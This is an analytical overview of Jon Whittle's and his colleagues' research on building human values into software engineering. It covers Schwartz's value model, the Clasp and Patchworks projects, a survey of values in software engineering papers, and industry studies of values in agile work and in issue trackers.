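# Jon Whittle's research programme on human values in software engineering

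## Human values in software and the first projects with charities, to 2017

Jon Whittle is a software engineering researcher who led the Operationalizing Human Values in Software group at Monash University in Melbourne and, from 2020 to 2025, directed Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He and various co-authors argue that people who build software should handle values such as fairness, privacy and inclusion as deliberately as they handle security or cost. Software teams write security requirements, test for weaknesses and fix what they find, but Whittle argues that they have no comparable routine for most other values. His work on this problem grew out of projects with homeless people and autistic adults in north-west England, which he oversaw at Lancaster University before moving to Monash.

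### Values, and how they differ from ethics

In this work, human values are whatever a person, an organisation or a society considers important in life, such as privacy, equality or pleasure. The idea comes from social psychology, chiefly from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance from person to person and guide people's choices. Values are more general than attitudes, which concern particular things such as a law or a neighbour. Someone who prizes security will consider it when voting, buying a house and choosing a password.

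Schwartz's model groups dozens of specific values into ten categories, each with its own underlying goal.

| Category | Goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change, partly self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
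| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
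| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows form a ring, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring categories have similar motives, so a person can usually pursue achievement and power together. Categories on opposite sides conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for example, because someone intent on personal success has less time for people who need help. Schwartz found this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added local values that they thought the survey had missed, but no eleventh category emerged, though Schwartz concedes that no test can prove the list complete.

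Schwartz (2022) points out that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, and hardly ever in a single act. This probably makes software a hard case. A designer chooses a default setting once for every user, which is close to a single act, so the designer has to deal in one decision with a conflict that one person might spread over a week.

The model does not rank its categories morally. *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* (Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues, 2019) defines ethics as the moral expectations that a society agrees on, whereas a value may be good or bad. Wealth is therefore a value just as social justice is, and a firm that aims to dominate its market has values in the same sense as a charity does.

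### Earlier approaches and "values-first"

Researchers in human-computer interaction had worked on values since the late 1980s. Value sensitive design is their family of methods for finding out what stakeholders value and designing for it, mostly through interviews, observation and focus groups. A related school, values in design, studies how social values become part of technology and encourages engineers to speak up when a design goes against them. In value-based software engineering, by contrast, "value" largely means the economic worth of the software.

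Whittle and his co-authors think that nobody had applied earlier work on values to everyday programming techniques such as design patterns (reusable solutions to common problems), refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and penetration tests. Value sensitive design and values in design come from social science, and their methods apply to high-level decisions. Value-based software engineering was already part of the discipline, but it dealt mainly with monetary value.

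Ferrario, Simm and colleagues, not Whittle, introduced the term "values-first software engineering" in their 2016 paper *Values-First SE*. The term means making the values of everyone involved an explicit starting point for software decisions. The group had tried value sensitive design and found it awkward for this purpose, because it gave them methods but no fixed list of values to carry from one project to the next. It also emphasised values with ethical import, while they wanted to consider every value at play, including ambition and the wish for status.

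Whittle did not co-write that paper, but its lead authors worked on his project. Lancaster University lists him as principal investigator of Catalyst, a £1.9 million programme on technology for social change, with Maria Angela Ferrario as team lead and Will Simm on the team. He co-wrote *Software engineering for 'social good'* (2014) and *Values in computing* (2017) with them. The 2014 paper sets out the group's working method, which they named Speedplay. Speedplay combines participatory design, where future users help make decisions, with agile development, where programmers build in short cycles and show each version to the people it is for. Catalyst ran twelve projects in three years, the larger ones lasting six to nine months.

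### Clasp

Clasp, a device for tracking anxiety, came out of the second of those larger projects. Many autistic people calm themselves by stimming, which means repeating a movement, often with an object, such as pulling at a bracelet or stroking something soft. The team put a sensor into the object. The prototype was a stress ball that signalled to a phone over Bluetooth whenever the user squeezed it, and the phone kept a log. The log, combined with location data and a diary, could help users work out what made them anxious and whether a coping strategy was helping. Users could also turn to a network of peers for support.

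About fifty autistic adults, carers and relatives took part. A core group of five autistic adults and their supporters worked most closely with the developers, in three rounds: individual interviews and questionnaires, then group sessions, then four weeks of ordinary use. Each round ended with a new version. Two team members then mapped the resulting requirements onto Schwartz's values by hand.

The team placed one of those values, reputation, on the conservation side of the circle. The participants expressed it as "it won't embarrass me". They wanted to share information safely and feared exposing their anxiety on social media. The developers therefore avoided the well-known networks and used Diaspora, a social network that keeps its data on independently run servers and allows invented identities.

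The team treated control in a similar way. They decided that Clasp should do more than collect data from passive sensors, because users wanted to be in charge. Whittle and colleagues quote the resulting requirement: "The system shall allow users to view and modify data collected." The developers wrote under it: "Why? To support the value of feeling in control when reacting to stress."

The users' values and the team's own fell on opposite sides of the circle. The users' values were mainly self-enhancement and conservation, while the researchers' were self-transcendence and openness to change. Ferrario and colleagues note that psychologists link the users' side with anxiety and vulnerability. That fits, but the result may reflect little about these users in particular, because the team derived their values from requirements for an anxiety device. Almost anyone asked what they want from such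 a device would mention safety and control.

Neither profile covered the local authority, which was also a partner. It wanted an information portal to attract autistic adults whom its services had not yet reached. According to Whittle, Ferrario and Simm (2020), in *Community-University Research*, the postdoctoral researchers chose Clasp, which the core users preferred, and the dispute was never fully resolved. A senior academic left the project. The authority's representative also considered leaving, but stayed and supported Clasp.

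The successor, Snap, was a stretchy wristband that recorded when its wearer tugged at it. The designers wanted wearers to own their data, so the band stored everything until the wearer agreed to share it. Five people tried it for three weeks. Two were surprised to learn afterwards that the band could send data wirelessly. The developers had not finished the encryption in time for the trial.

### Patchworks

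The practice of working from a list of values began one project earlier, with homeless people in Morecambe. Their internet access was patchy, and many led lives that made it hard to keep track of appointments. Lancaster University's *Patchworks* page describes the project's solution, a shoebox-sized printer called #Pat. A caseworker emailed a list of appointments to an address linked to a chip in a card or wristband, which cost less than a pound. The chip's owner held it against the box to print the latest list, so nobody needed a phone.

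Midway through, the partners felt that the values they associated with "technology innovation" (competitiveness, novelty and excellence) did not suit a homeless charity. Someone suggested Schwartz's model, which campaigners on social issues had already adopted. The team printed a detailed version as a poster and used it to draft a mission statement listing respect, trust, empowerment and mutual understanding as the values that had to drive the work.

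Whittle and colleagues describe the conflict as one between developers who wanted to invent something and a charity that needed a new website. A website was outside the scope of a research project, so the team put the charity in touch with a local web developer. The charity got its site for free, and the experimental work continued.

*Community-University Research*, by the same authors, gives a messier account. The team had to choose between the printer and a handheld microbe detector. Homeless people could have used the detector to measure the state of the rooms they lived in and shown the results to politicians, but landlords might have marked the people using it as troublemakers or closed the accommodation. Service users and the postdoctoral researchers were still keen on the detector because it gave marginalised people a voice. Representatives of the charity and the university backed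 the printer, and the team chose it. Some service users and volunteers then stopped coming to the workshops.

Like the developers, the homeless participants favoured the more radical machine. They did so for the sake of empowerment, a value in the mission statement. The charity's managers could have cited empowerment too, since a working printer would help people get to their appointments. Agreeing on the value had therefore not settled what to build. The charity, Signposts, lost its funding and closed its Morecambe branch soon after the project ended.

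### Three techniques and the evidence for them

Whittle and his co-authors drew their advice from three projects of this kind, including Clasp and Patchworks. Their main invention is the values portrait, a short structured text describing what a value means in one project and how it affects the design. Stakeholders first pick the values that matter to them from Schwartz's set, using their own words if his don't suit. They then refine each value into plainer statements, as the Clasp group did with reputation. Finally, the team extracts requirements from these statements and adds them to those it gathered in the usual way.

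The second technique is the "why" line, which records the value behind a requirement. Engineers commonly divide requirements into functional ones, which describe what a system does, and non-functional ones, which describe how it does it. A value can be the reason for either. With the reason written down, a developer who is tempted months later to drop the data-editing screen can see why it was included.

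The third is the critical friend, a member of the agile team whose job is to object when a design decision threatens the agreed values. Agile teams already include someone who speaks for the customer, so adding this role requires no new process. The authors say it prompted discussion and sometimes led to a different decision, but they give no example of one.

The researchers rightly call the work exploratory. They used participatory action research, in which researchers join the activity they study and try to improve it. Their partners were all non-profits that already had clear ideas about their values, and they say that commercial settings need further research; trials in companies came later. The same people devised the portraits, applied them and judged that they "proved effective", and there was no comparison with a similar team building a similar device without portraits. This makes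 it hard to tell how much the portraits contributed. In Diaspora, for example, the portrait gives a clear trail from a participant's worry to a technical choice, but a competent designer who had simply listened to the participants might have made the same choice. The projects do establish that non-programmers and developers can produce such a trail together within nine months, on real software. Even that was not routine. Whittle and colleagues admit that, across Catalyst as a whole, teams captured their shared values only some of the time.

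The list is also open to an objection of principle. If it is morally neutral, it can be used to show that the council's wishes and the autistic users' wishes lie on different parts of a circle, but not to decide whose values should take priority. Value sensitive design favours values of ethical import, which at least gives a starting point for that decision.

The Lancaster authors would answer that a team should map all the values before judging any of them, because it cannot weigh conflicts it has not noticed. They found that stakeholders with very different needs often share a few core values, so the team should write these down at the start and use them to guide big decisions. If the software cannot satisfy a value, the team should look for a remedy outside the software, as with the charity's website.

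This is sensible advice for partners who already have much in common. The website required little from the project and resolved a real grievance. But in both projects, those with the power to make the hardest choice made it: researchers in one case and institutions in the other. Some of those who lost out left. Users of a commercial product usually have no part in such decisions. The authors are not entirely neutral either. For discussing values they recommend the *Common Cause Handbook*, which favours intrinsic values such as mutual help over extrinsic ones such as personal ambition. This moral preference may be a good one, but it does not come from Schwartz's circular model of values.

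### Measuring developers' own values

Clasp had shown that developers bring values of their own, and the Lancaster group then built tools for drawing these out, without Whittle as an author. *Measuring Human Values in Software Engineering* (Winter, Forshaw and Ferrario, 2018) introduced the Values Q-Sort, in which a practitioner arranges statements on a grid by their importance to a current project and then explains the result in an interview. The researchers matched the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, to a newer list of 19 values by Schwartz, and took most of the statements from the code. Four of the values, including pleasure, had no counterpart there, so the researchers wrote those statements themselves. Twelve practitioners took part, and a statistical analysis sorted their answers into three types, such as the "intrinsically-driven,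 socially-concerned" engineer. Each type rests on two or three people, four of the twelve fitted none of them clearly, and the three types together account for 53% of the variation. They are therefore prompts for discussion at most, which is roughly how the researchers advise using them. *Towards a Systematic Study of Values in SE*, by Winter, Forshaw and colleagues, reports a companion survey of 151 computing researchers, in which 92% thought values shape technology, but there was little clarity about which values or how. The Q-Sort may have been most useful in the classroom, where one group of students ranked non-discrimination near the top for a train journey planner and began by designing the search for disabled people, parents of young children and the elderly.

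## The case made at Monash, 2018 to 2020

At Lancaster, Whittle and his colleagues had tried to start individual projects from their users' values. At Monash, he and a new group argued that all of software engineering should work this way. They also measured how much of the field's leading research already dealt with values.

### The argument

In *Is Your Software Valueless?*, a 2019 article in the magazine *IEEE Software*, Whittle states flatly that software development ignores human values. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

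1. Society relies on software, and the way people design software fundamentally influences society.
2. The software we rely on neither aligns with nor respects values that we would all claim to care about, such as transparency, gender diversity, social justice and personal integrity.
3. For fifty years software engineers have concentrated on functionality, cost, safety, availability and security. They have treated broader values, such as compassion, as a side concern.
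4. Software engineers should therefore give these broader values a central place in their methods.

In their article on Clasp and Patchworks, Whittle and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat values as "first class entities". The argument for this holds only if software goes wrong because engineers lack methods for handling values, and not for some other reason.

Security is the model for bringing human values into software engineering. Hussain, Mougouei and Whittle (2018), in *Integrating Social Values into Software Design Patterns*, recall that early software methods focused on functionality, and that performance, safety and security came later. Engineers learned to manage each of these from the start of a project, and doing so for security reduced the economic damage from breaches.

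Like security, values are also hard to confine to one part of a program. A company that wants its personnel system to treat men and women equally has to look at leave requests, promotions and flexible working, and a different module handles each. Engineers call this a cross-cutting concern. Whittle had already co-developed MATA, a design tool for such concerns. A designer describes the concern once, and the tool weaves it into the main design and detects conflicts with other concerns. This experience probably explains some of his confidence that engineering techniques can handle values.

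Schwartz's list of human values includes wealth and power, though, and plenty of software serves both well, so the claim that software ignores human values cannot be literally true. Whittle's complaint is about which values software serves, so he needs a standard from outside the list. One candidate is the values that companies state for themselves. Whittle and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 83 of the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms listed in London, stated corporate values, typically social ones. Checking a firm's software against its own stated values avoids imposing anyone else's morality, but the check can't be applied to a firm that hasn't stated any.

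### Volkswagen, Hurricane Irma and Amazon

The group supports the causal link with well-known scandals, three of which it cites repeatedly. A better method would have helped much more in some of these three than in others.

Volkswagen's software kept the emissions controls working during laboratory tests and suppressed them on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxide than the law allowed. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that this was deliberate and contradicted the company's stated value of "responsible thinking". It does not look like a failure of engineering method, because the software did what its designers wanted, and a team deceiving a regulator will not write an honest "why" line under the requirement. A critical friend might have objected early, or a paper trail might have made the deception riskier, but methods for handling values mostly help people who are trying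 to respect them.

The air fares are a less clear case. In the slides for their 2018 talk, Hussain and colleagues show the price of a flight from Miami to Phoenix rising from $547 to more than $3,000 as people tried to escape Hurricane Irma. They call the overcharging unintentional and quote a remark from the *New York Times* that the system had "no ethics valves". But the airlines did intend fares to rise with demand. The designers apparently overlooked demand from people under orders to evacuate. Routinely asking whom the pricing rule might hurt could well have revealed this missing requirement for an unusual situation, but someone at the airline would still have had to agree to cap fares and give up the revenue.

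Amazon's case suits the argument best. The company used software to decide which US postcodes would get free same-day delivery, and its choices were biased against minority neighbourhoods. Whittle and colleagues list the software among systems that behaved in ways their designers did not intend. If that is right, nobody had anything to hide, and comparing the chosen postcodes with census data before launch would have exposed the problem. Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou had published a method for testing software for discrimination in 2017, so the engineering routine that Whittle wanted was already being developed for one value, fairness. The census comparison would not have settled what Amazon should do if the excluded areas were also the less profitable ones.

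The argument that neglecting values is expensive depends heavily on Volkswagen, the case that a better method was least likely to prevent. Whittle and colleagues report that the company's chief executive resigned, its share price fell by 30% and its sales fell by 25% within a year. They give no comparable figures for the airlines or Amazon.

Hussain and colleagues also apply the idea of a values breach too broadly. Their examples include two failed payroll systems, Novopay in New Zealand and another in Queensland, which cost governments a great deal of money and damaged their reputation for delivering reliable systems. Ordinary software engineering already tries to prevent such failures. If an unreliable payroll system counts as a breach of values, so does almost any serious software failure, and the examples don't show a specific gap in existing methods.

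### The research roadmap

*Operationalizing human values in software* (2018), by Davoud Mougouei, Harsha Perera, Waqar Hussain, Rifat Shams and Whittle, sets out the group's research plan. They use "operationalising" to mean integrating values into software in a way that people can verify. They name three obstacles and propose a line of research for each.

| Obstacle | Proposed research |
|---|---|
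| Values are hard to define in a way that people can put into practice | Establish practical definitions |
| Existing design decisions mostly take no account of values | Integrate values into software design |
| Values are hard to determine and quantify in software | Measure values during development |

The values portraits from Lancaster were already a partial answer to the problem of definition, but measurement looks harder. A tester can confirm that Clasp lets users view and change their data, but cannot tell by running the program whether users feel in control. So a team could meet every requirement it derived from a value and still not deliver that value.

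Mougouei, the roadmap's first author, later applied the idea to program code. *Engineering Human Values in Software through Value Programming* (Mougouei, 2020) proposes annotating code with the values it affects and then inspecting it for "value smells", conditions that lead to bias or to breaches of values. The name echoes "code smells", which are signs of poor structure in code.

Aydemir and Dalpiaz (2018) presented similar work at the same workshop where Hussain presented the work on design patterns. *A Roadmap for Ethics-Aware Software Engineering* offers a framework for analysing an ethical problem by whether it lies in the software or in the process of making it, which value is at stake, and whether it threatens users or developers. Aydemir and Dalpiaz start from ethical values, whereas the Monash group starts from all the values on Schwartz's list.

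Whittle and colleagues also claimed in 2019 that no systematic method existed for defining, refining and monitoring values throughout development. That claim is now somewhat dated. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM*, describe a step-by-step method that combines ethics with risk management and systems engineering. The method is now part of a published standard, and they report that several case studies have tested it. However, *Supporting Value-Aware Software Engineering Through Traceability and Value Tactics* (2025) still finds "no mature approach" to treating values as a primary concern.

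### Design patterns that carry values

The most detailed early proposal concerns the roadmap's second obstacle, design. Programmers reuse design patterns constantly, so Hussain and colleagues reasoned that a pattern could carry a value into many programs. A pattern's description normally covers the problem, the solution and the trade-offs. The group proposed adding an entry that names the values the pattern supports and any conflicts between them, which they called "valuefying" the pattern.

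The slides cite a precedent, a public collection of 53 patterns for privacy. One of them, location granularity, concerns how precisely an application reports where a user is. The speakers asked whether the other values in Schwartz's model deserved similar attention.

They outlined a six-part "Value-Design Hub" to produce such patterns. A Connector gathers observations from users, designers and social scientists. A Classifier records which values an existing pattern supports or harms, and a Pattern Maker extends patterns or creates new ones. A Guide helps designers choose among them, since a pattern that supports one value may harm another. A Monitor collects feedback from real use, and a Maintainer keeps the library up to date.

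Their worked example compares the websites of two national parks. An earlier study by Aaron Marcus and Emilie West Gould had found that the American site emphasised the visitor's aims and activities, while the Costa Rican one played down the individual tourist in favour of nature and a national agenda. The Classifier would label the American design individualist and the Costa Rican one collectivist, so designers of a new site could choose the style that suited their users.

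The example shows that a website's content reflects a culture, but it is little evidence about the patterns that programmers use to structure code. Hussain and colleagues do not identify a pattern that caused any of the scandals they cite. They also concede that a pattern's effect can change when other patterns are present, which makes a fixed label doubtful. The Monitor might track users' behaviour and even their facial expressions to detect breaches of values, a practice that would itself need scrutiny. The framework was a proposal, and they left its validation to future projects.

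### Breach records and assurance cases

Security engineers learn from public records of past flaws. Hussain and colleagues proposed a similar list of values breaches, comparing it to the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of known security weaknesses. Whittle and colleagues repeated the idea in 2019, suggesting repositories like those of CERT, the computer security emergency response organisation, so that developers could avoid earlier mistakes.

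A record of the Irma fares might well have prompted another airline to add a cap. But such a list would be harder to compile than its security equivalent. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, and almost everyone agrees that it is a flaw, whereas people disagree about whether a high fare is unfair. In *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026) observe that reported violations are still hard to verify because existing methods detect them without explaining how they come about.

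Whittle and colleagues also suggested values assurance cases. An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets some standard, and safety engineers have long prepared them for regulators. A values version would give a regulator evidence that the organisation had properly considered human values. This would at least put pressure on firms that do not want to consider them, which the other proposals hardly do. The weakness is that a firm can manipulate the evidence, as Volkswagen did with software designed to produce favourable results in an official test. A regulator would therefore need to check the evidence independently, in Volkswagen's case by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

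### Counting values in 1,350 papers

Whittle's third premise, that the discipline neglects most values, is the easiest to check. For *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (2020), Perera, Hussain, Whittle and four colleagues examined 1,350 papers published from 2015 to 2018 at two leading conferences, ICSE and ESEC/FSE, and in two leading journals, TSE and TOSEM.

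In a pilot with 49 papers, the researchers found that almost every paper seemed relevant to some value, since a testing tool is helpful to testers and any research adds to wisdom. For the main study, they therefore counted a paper as "directly relevant" only if its main focus was to define, refine, measure or validate a value, or to propose a solution that addresses one, which ruled out papers that only claimed in passing to benefit society.

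Seven raters divided the papers at random, with two raters for each paper. They read only the title, abstract and keywords, which had taken about four minutes per paper in the pilot. A rater could assign up to three of Schwartz's 58 values, or choose a new category, "Holistic View", for papers about values in general. When two raters disagreed, they met to discuss the paper, and a third joined them if necessary.

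They judged 216 papers (16%) directly relevant and 1,105 not, and could not agree on the other 29. The share of relevant papers showed no significant trend over the four years, but it varied widely between venues. The percentages below are shares of all the papers in each venue.

| Venue | Papers | Directly relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSE, main track | 405 | 72 | 18% |
| ICSE, industry track | 118 | 24 | 20% |
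| ICSE, society track | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| ESEC/FSE, main track | 512 | 65 | 13% |
| TSE | 215 | 23 | 11% |
| TOSEM | 64 | 3 | 5% |

About 18% of conference papers were relevant, against 9% of journal papers. These rates are a better comparison than the figure Perera and colleagues stress, that 88% of the relevant papers appeared at conferences, because conferences published 79% of all the papers.

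Security was the largest category. According to an earlier version of the study, by Perera, Mougouei and colleagues (2019), the raters agreed on a category for 195 of the 216 papers and put 80 of those under security. Whittle complains that engineers look after security and neglect other values, so the papers on those other values matter most to his case. There were 115 of them, about 8.5% of all the papers examined. Even if none of the 21 papers without an agreed category concerned security, the share would rise only to about 10%.

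Some of the remaining papers have little to do with values in the everyday sense. The most common value was "helpful", with 38 papers, and the published example is a portal for newcomers to open-source software projects. In the 2019 version, the researchers suggest that much of this work aims to help software engineers themselves. Their example for "protecting the environment" is a technique for making mobile apps use less energy, but the reason given in the quoted abstract is the limits of phone batteries. Counting it as environmental research requires the kind of indirect argument that the raters had agreed to avoid. Given these examples, 8.5% could be too high.

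Other features of the study lower the number. A paper may address a value without mentioning it in the abstract. The study also covers only four venues, leaving out specialist conferences on requirements engineering and human-computer interaction, where research on values is more likely to appear. Perera and colleagues accept both limits, and defend their choice of venues by arguing that work outside the leading ones gets less attention.

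The raters were apparently the authors, who had a stake in the result. In the 2019 version, they say they did the research to verify their hypothesis that the field neglects values. They report very high agreement between raters, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they calculated it after the discussions. A kappa of 0.92 is about what 29 unresolved papers out of 1,350 would give, so it mostly reflects how few disputes were left. It does not show whether two people reading alone would have reached the same judgement, which matters because "directly relevant" is a loose category.

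The finding that 35 of the 58 values had no paper is less reliable than the 16% figure. According to the 2019 version, the raters agreed on a specific value for only 115 of the 216 relevant papers, so some of the other 101 may have dealt with values that appear to be missing. (The 115 papers here are not the same 115 that remain after removing security.)

The study also does not establish what share of papers should concern human values. Perera and colleagues recognise that a paper on a new technique for analysing code need not, and they call the right target an open question. They think it should be higher than 16%, because so many values received no attention. That is more an argument for covering a wider range of values than for publishing more papers about them, since one paper on each of the 35 missing values would have filled the gap and added less than three percentage points.

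They also insist that every value on the list is relevant to software, including "mature love", since someone might want to design a system that supports it. This is true of particular products, but it does not follow that general research on building software needs to cover mature love, any more than research on concrete needs to cover every purpose a building might have.

The authors toned down their conclusions between versions. In 2019 they wrote that the extent to which the field "ignores human values is significant". In the final paper they reported the same counts but wrote that it would be premature to conclude that software engineering research ignores values. The data support the more cautious conclusion that the leading venues publish little research aimed directly at values other than security. The study examined only publications, so it does not show how practising engineers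 behave, although Whittle's premise was also about them.

### Where privacy belongs

The raters could move a value out of the category where Schwartz puts it, and they often moved privacy. Schwartz places privacy under self-direction, next to freedom and independence, but the raters put 12 privacy papers under security. This and other moves gave security 80 papers instead of the 55 it would have had under Schwartz's scheme, and left self-direction with 6 instead of 21.

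Perera and colleagues say that such differences do not affect their overall results. That is true of the count of 216 relevant papers, but not of the prominence of security. With Schwartz's categories, security's share of the 195 papers falls from 41% to 28%, and the other papers in that group rise from 8.5% to about 10% of all papers.

The two placements reflect different ideas of what privacy is for. Privacy as a form of security means keeping data away from people who should not have it, and encryption is a typical solution. Privacy as a form of self-direction means that people decide what others may know about them, which calls for consent and for ways to inspect and change one's data. A product can provide either without the other. Snap's wearers, for instance, had the choice but not the encryption, while another company might encrypt everything and never ask permission.

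Other parts of the scheme fitted poorly too. Sustainability, a common topic in software research, is not on Schwartz's list, so the raters had to classify it as "protecting the environment" or "unity with nature". Perera and colleagues suggest adapting the model to software engineering but urge extreme care, because researchers have spent decades validating it across cultures. For example, moving privacy permanently to security would match how engineers already think, but would remove the reminder that users may want choice as well as protection.

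## Studies of companies, project records and users, 2019 to 2023

After counting research papers, the Monash group studied how working engineers treat values. It interviewed practitioners, read project records and analysed complaints from users. It also surveyed methods that other researchers had proposed.

### The OVIS group

The group was known as OVIS for short. Whittle went on co-writing its papers after he moved to Data61, and he was principal supervisor of the doctoral theses by Harsha Perera and Arif Nurwidyantoro, which cover much of the work below. Monash University's *Projects* includes these five:

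| Project | Aim | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Values modelling, with Gunter Mussbacher of McGill University | Compare possible features by their effect on stakeholders' values | Two papers in 2020 |
| Values debt | Classify the values that a team has left out or implemented poorly | None listed |
| Value-logue | Catalogue good practice for privacy, accessibility, sustainability and other values | None listed |
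| Measuring values | Develop tests and inspections for values at each stage of development | None listed |
| PROTIC, with Oxfam in Bangladesh | Build a phone information system and a community hub for farmers in isolated areas | Studies of farmers' values by members of the project |

The "None listed" entries are based on Monash University's *Publications*, which is incomplete. It omits a study of app reviews that Whittle co-wrote. Still, the project aimed most directly at measuring values seems to have produced no paper of its own. The group's 2018 roadmap had named measurement as one of three obstacles, along with defining values and designing for them.

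Two PROTIC researchers, Rifat Shams and Gillian Oliver, worked with Whittle and others on what women farmers in Bangladesh want from agriculture apps. According to Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, they gave 193 women a standard values questionnaire. The women rated conformity and security as most important, and power, hedonism and stimulation as least. A Monash thesis, *Operationalising values in mobile applications*, identifies 22 values that the farmers expected in such apps. Existing apps reflected 15 and ignored or violated seven. Pleasure is one of the seven, but it belongs to hedonism, which the women ranked near the bottom, so a list of missing values isn't enough for a developer to decide which gap to close first.

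Monash names partners for these projects but no funder. The Australian Research Council funded related work at the university through a fellowship held by John Grundy. ARDC's *Australian Laureate Fellowships* records the grant as just over $3 million, from 2020 to 2025, for "human-centric" software modelling. The fellowship supported a separate group, the HumaniSE Lab, which worked with OVIS on contact-tracing apps.

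### Inside organisations

The broadest study of practice was *Human Values in Software Engineering* (Hussain, Perera and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, including Whittle, interviewed 31 practitioners at two organisations, each with a strong values framework. They asked how the practitioners understood human values, how they addressed them in their work and what got in the way.

They found that an organisation's culture significantly influenced how its engineers dealt with values. In a later paper, the group reports that organisations of this kind consider values mainly when they choose projects and in early work on requirements and design. Privacy and security get some further attention when outside users try an unfinished version. The researchers suggest that this is because engineers know more techniques for the early stages, such as personas (invented profiles of typical users), and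 because teams expect little benefit from considering values later.

If that pattern is common, it is a weakness, because good intentions at the start of a project don't last without further effort. The encryption on Lancaster's Snap wristband, for example, was left unfinished.

Both organisations already took values seriously, so the comparison provides little evidence about ordinary firms. With only two cases, it is also hard to separate the effects of culture from those of size, sector or type of product. The interviews record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. The study is relevant to the roadmap's design obstacle because it shows that practitioners in sympathetic organisations can discuss values and describe some ways of handling them, but it does not test whether their software was any better as a result.

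*How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (Hussain, Shahin and colleagues, 2021) reports a related project, in which the researchers worked for a year with the IT unit of a large public organisation. The unit had about 500 staff and a handbook of values, and used the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), a method for coordinating many agile teams. The researchers interviewed 16 people and also observed about 45 hours of planning meetings, where 25 teams at a time talked mostly about functions, deadlines and who depended on whom. Accessibility or reliability occasionally appeared on a storyboard, but nobody explicitly discussed values. This is probably the programme's best evidence that engineers neglect values in practice, even where their employer has written them down, though it comes from one organisation. Interviewees suggested stating the value in the "so that" clause of a user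 story (a one-sentence note of what a user wants and why), appointing a values champion, a role similar to Lancaster's critical friend, or asking test users whether the software meets their expectations about values. One developer thought that raising values every day would be "too much overhead". Hussain and colleagues conclude that SAFe can take in human values "fairly easily", which goes further than their evidence, because nobody tried the changes during the study. Like the interviews at the two organisations, the study addresses the design obstacle and shows where a team could discuss values, but does not yet show any effect on the software.

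### Values in issue discussions

Software projects keep a list of "issues", where people report faults, request features and discuss both. Nurwidyantoro, Whittle and colleagues read 1,097 issue discussions from three Android apps (Firefox, K-9 Mail and Signal) and labelled the human values they found.

To do this they needed definitions that fitted software. Galster (2022) gave two in a talk. Dignity means maintaining honour and respect for users, which covers what information an app keeps about people and how they can unsubscribe. Inclusiveness means supporting different origins, languages and cultures, for example through the choice of languages in an app. These definitions are modest, but they deal with the roadmap's first obstacle better than Schwartz's bare list does, because a developer can recognise the situations they describe.

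About a third of the discussions contained at least one value. That figure may not hold for other apps. All three apps are open source, and Signal exists to provide private messaging, so its users are unusually interested in privacy. The researchers also counted a value wherever a discussion contained some notion of it, so a request for a Polish translation would count as raising inclusiveness even if nobody in the discussion thought of it that way.

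Labelling by hand is slow, so the team used its labels to train four standard kinds of classifier. The best was a small neural network. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the issues, tested it on the remaining tenth and repeated this until they had tested every part. On average, a test set of 110 issues gave these results:

| | Classifier reported a value | Classifier reported none |
|---|---|---|
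| Researchers had found a value | 27 | 10 |
| Researchers had found none | 20 | 53 |

The classifier caught nearly three quarters of the issues that contained values, but about four in ten of the issues it flagged contained none. Overall it was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a program that always answered "no value". The training and test issues came from the same three apps, so the results don't show how well it would do on other apps.

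A more serious limit is that the classifier detected only whether any value was present, not which one. The researchers had too few examples of each value to train it to tell them apart.

### The values dashboard

The classifier was meant to supply data for a dashboard that would show a team where values come up in its own project. Before building the dashboard, Nurwidyantoro, Hussain and colleagues showed a mock-up to 15 practitioners and interviewed each for about 47 minutes (*Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development*, 2021).

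Schwartz's 58 values overwhelmed the first three interviewees, so the researchers showed the others a random six. The practitioners agreed that values matter in software, and treated privacy and security as important in any product. They were much less sure what "capable", "achievement" or "pleasure" had to do with their work. When asked about wealth, one developer guessed it might mean not adding things that cost the user money.

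Nurwidyantoro and colleagues conclude that practitioners understand only the values already well known in software engineering, but their interviews suggest that some practitioners also handle unfamiliar values without using Schwartz's names for them. A system analyst described designing for users' language, education, culture and ability to pay, and others said they had considered independence or a sense of belonging. The vocabulary may be part of the difficulty, which is a good reason to prefer definitions like those from the issue study.

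The participants' agreement that values matter is weaker evidence. They volunteered after invitations through GitHub, social media and colleagues' contacts. The interviewers also explained human values with examples before asking for opinions, and few people would then say that values are unimportant.

The practitioners wanted the dashboard to find values automatically and let a team rank them. One designer, for example, would have ranked security first and pleasure third. The mock-up could show separate values because the researchers had labelled its issues by hand. The working version relied on the classifier, which could label an issue only as "Values" or "No Value", so teams could not use it to rank individual values.

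Ten more practitioners tried the working version of the dashboard. They thought it could raise awareness and help a team decide which issues to take up first, but they expected that badly written issues would make its results wrong and that some companies would not want it. One developer remarked that management sometimes does not bother with value-related issues. *On the Presence of Human Values in Software Development Artefacts* (Nurwidyantoro, 2022) brings together the labelling, the classifier and the dashboard. The work begins to address the measurement obstacle by counting the places where values come up, but it does not measure how well an app respects them. The ten practitioners also gave their opinions without using the dashboard to run a project.

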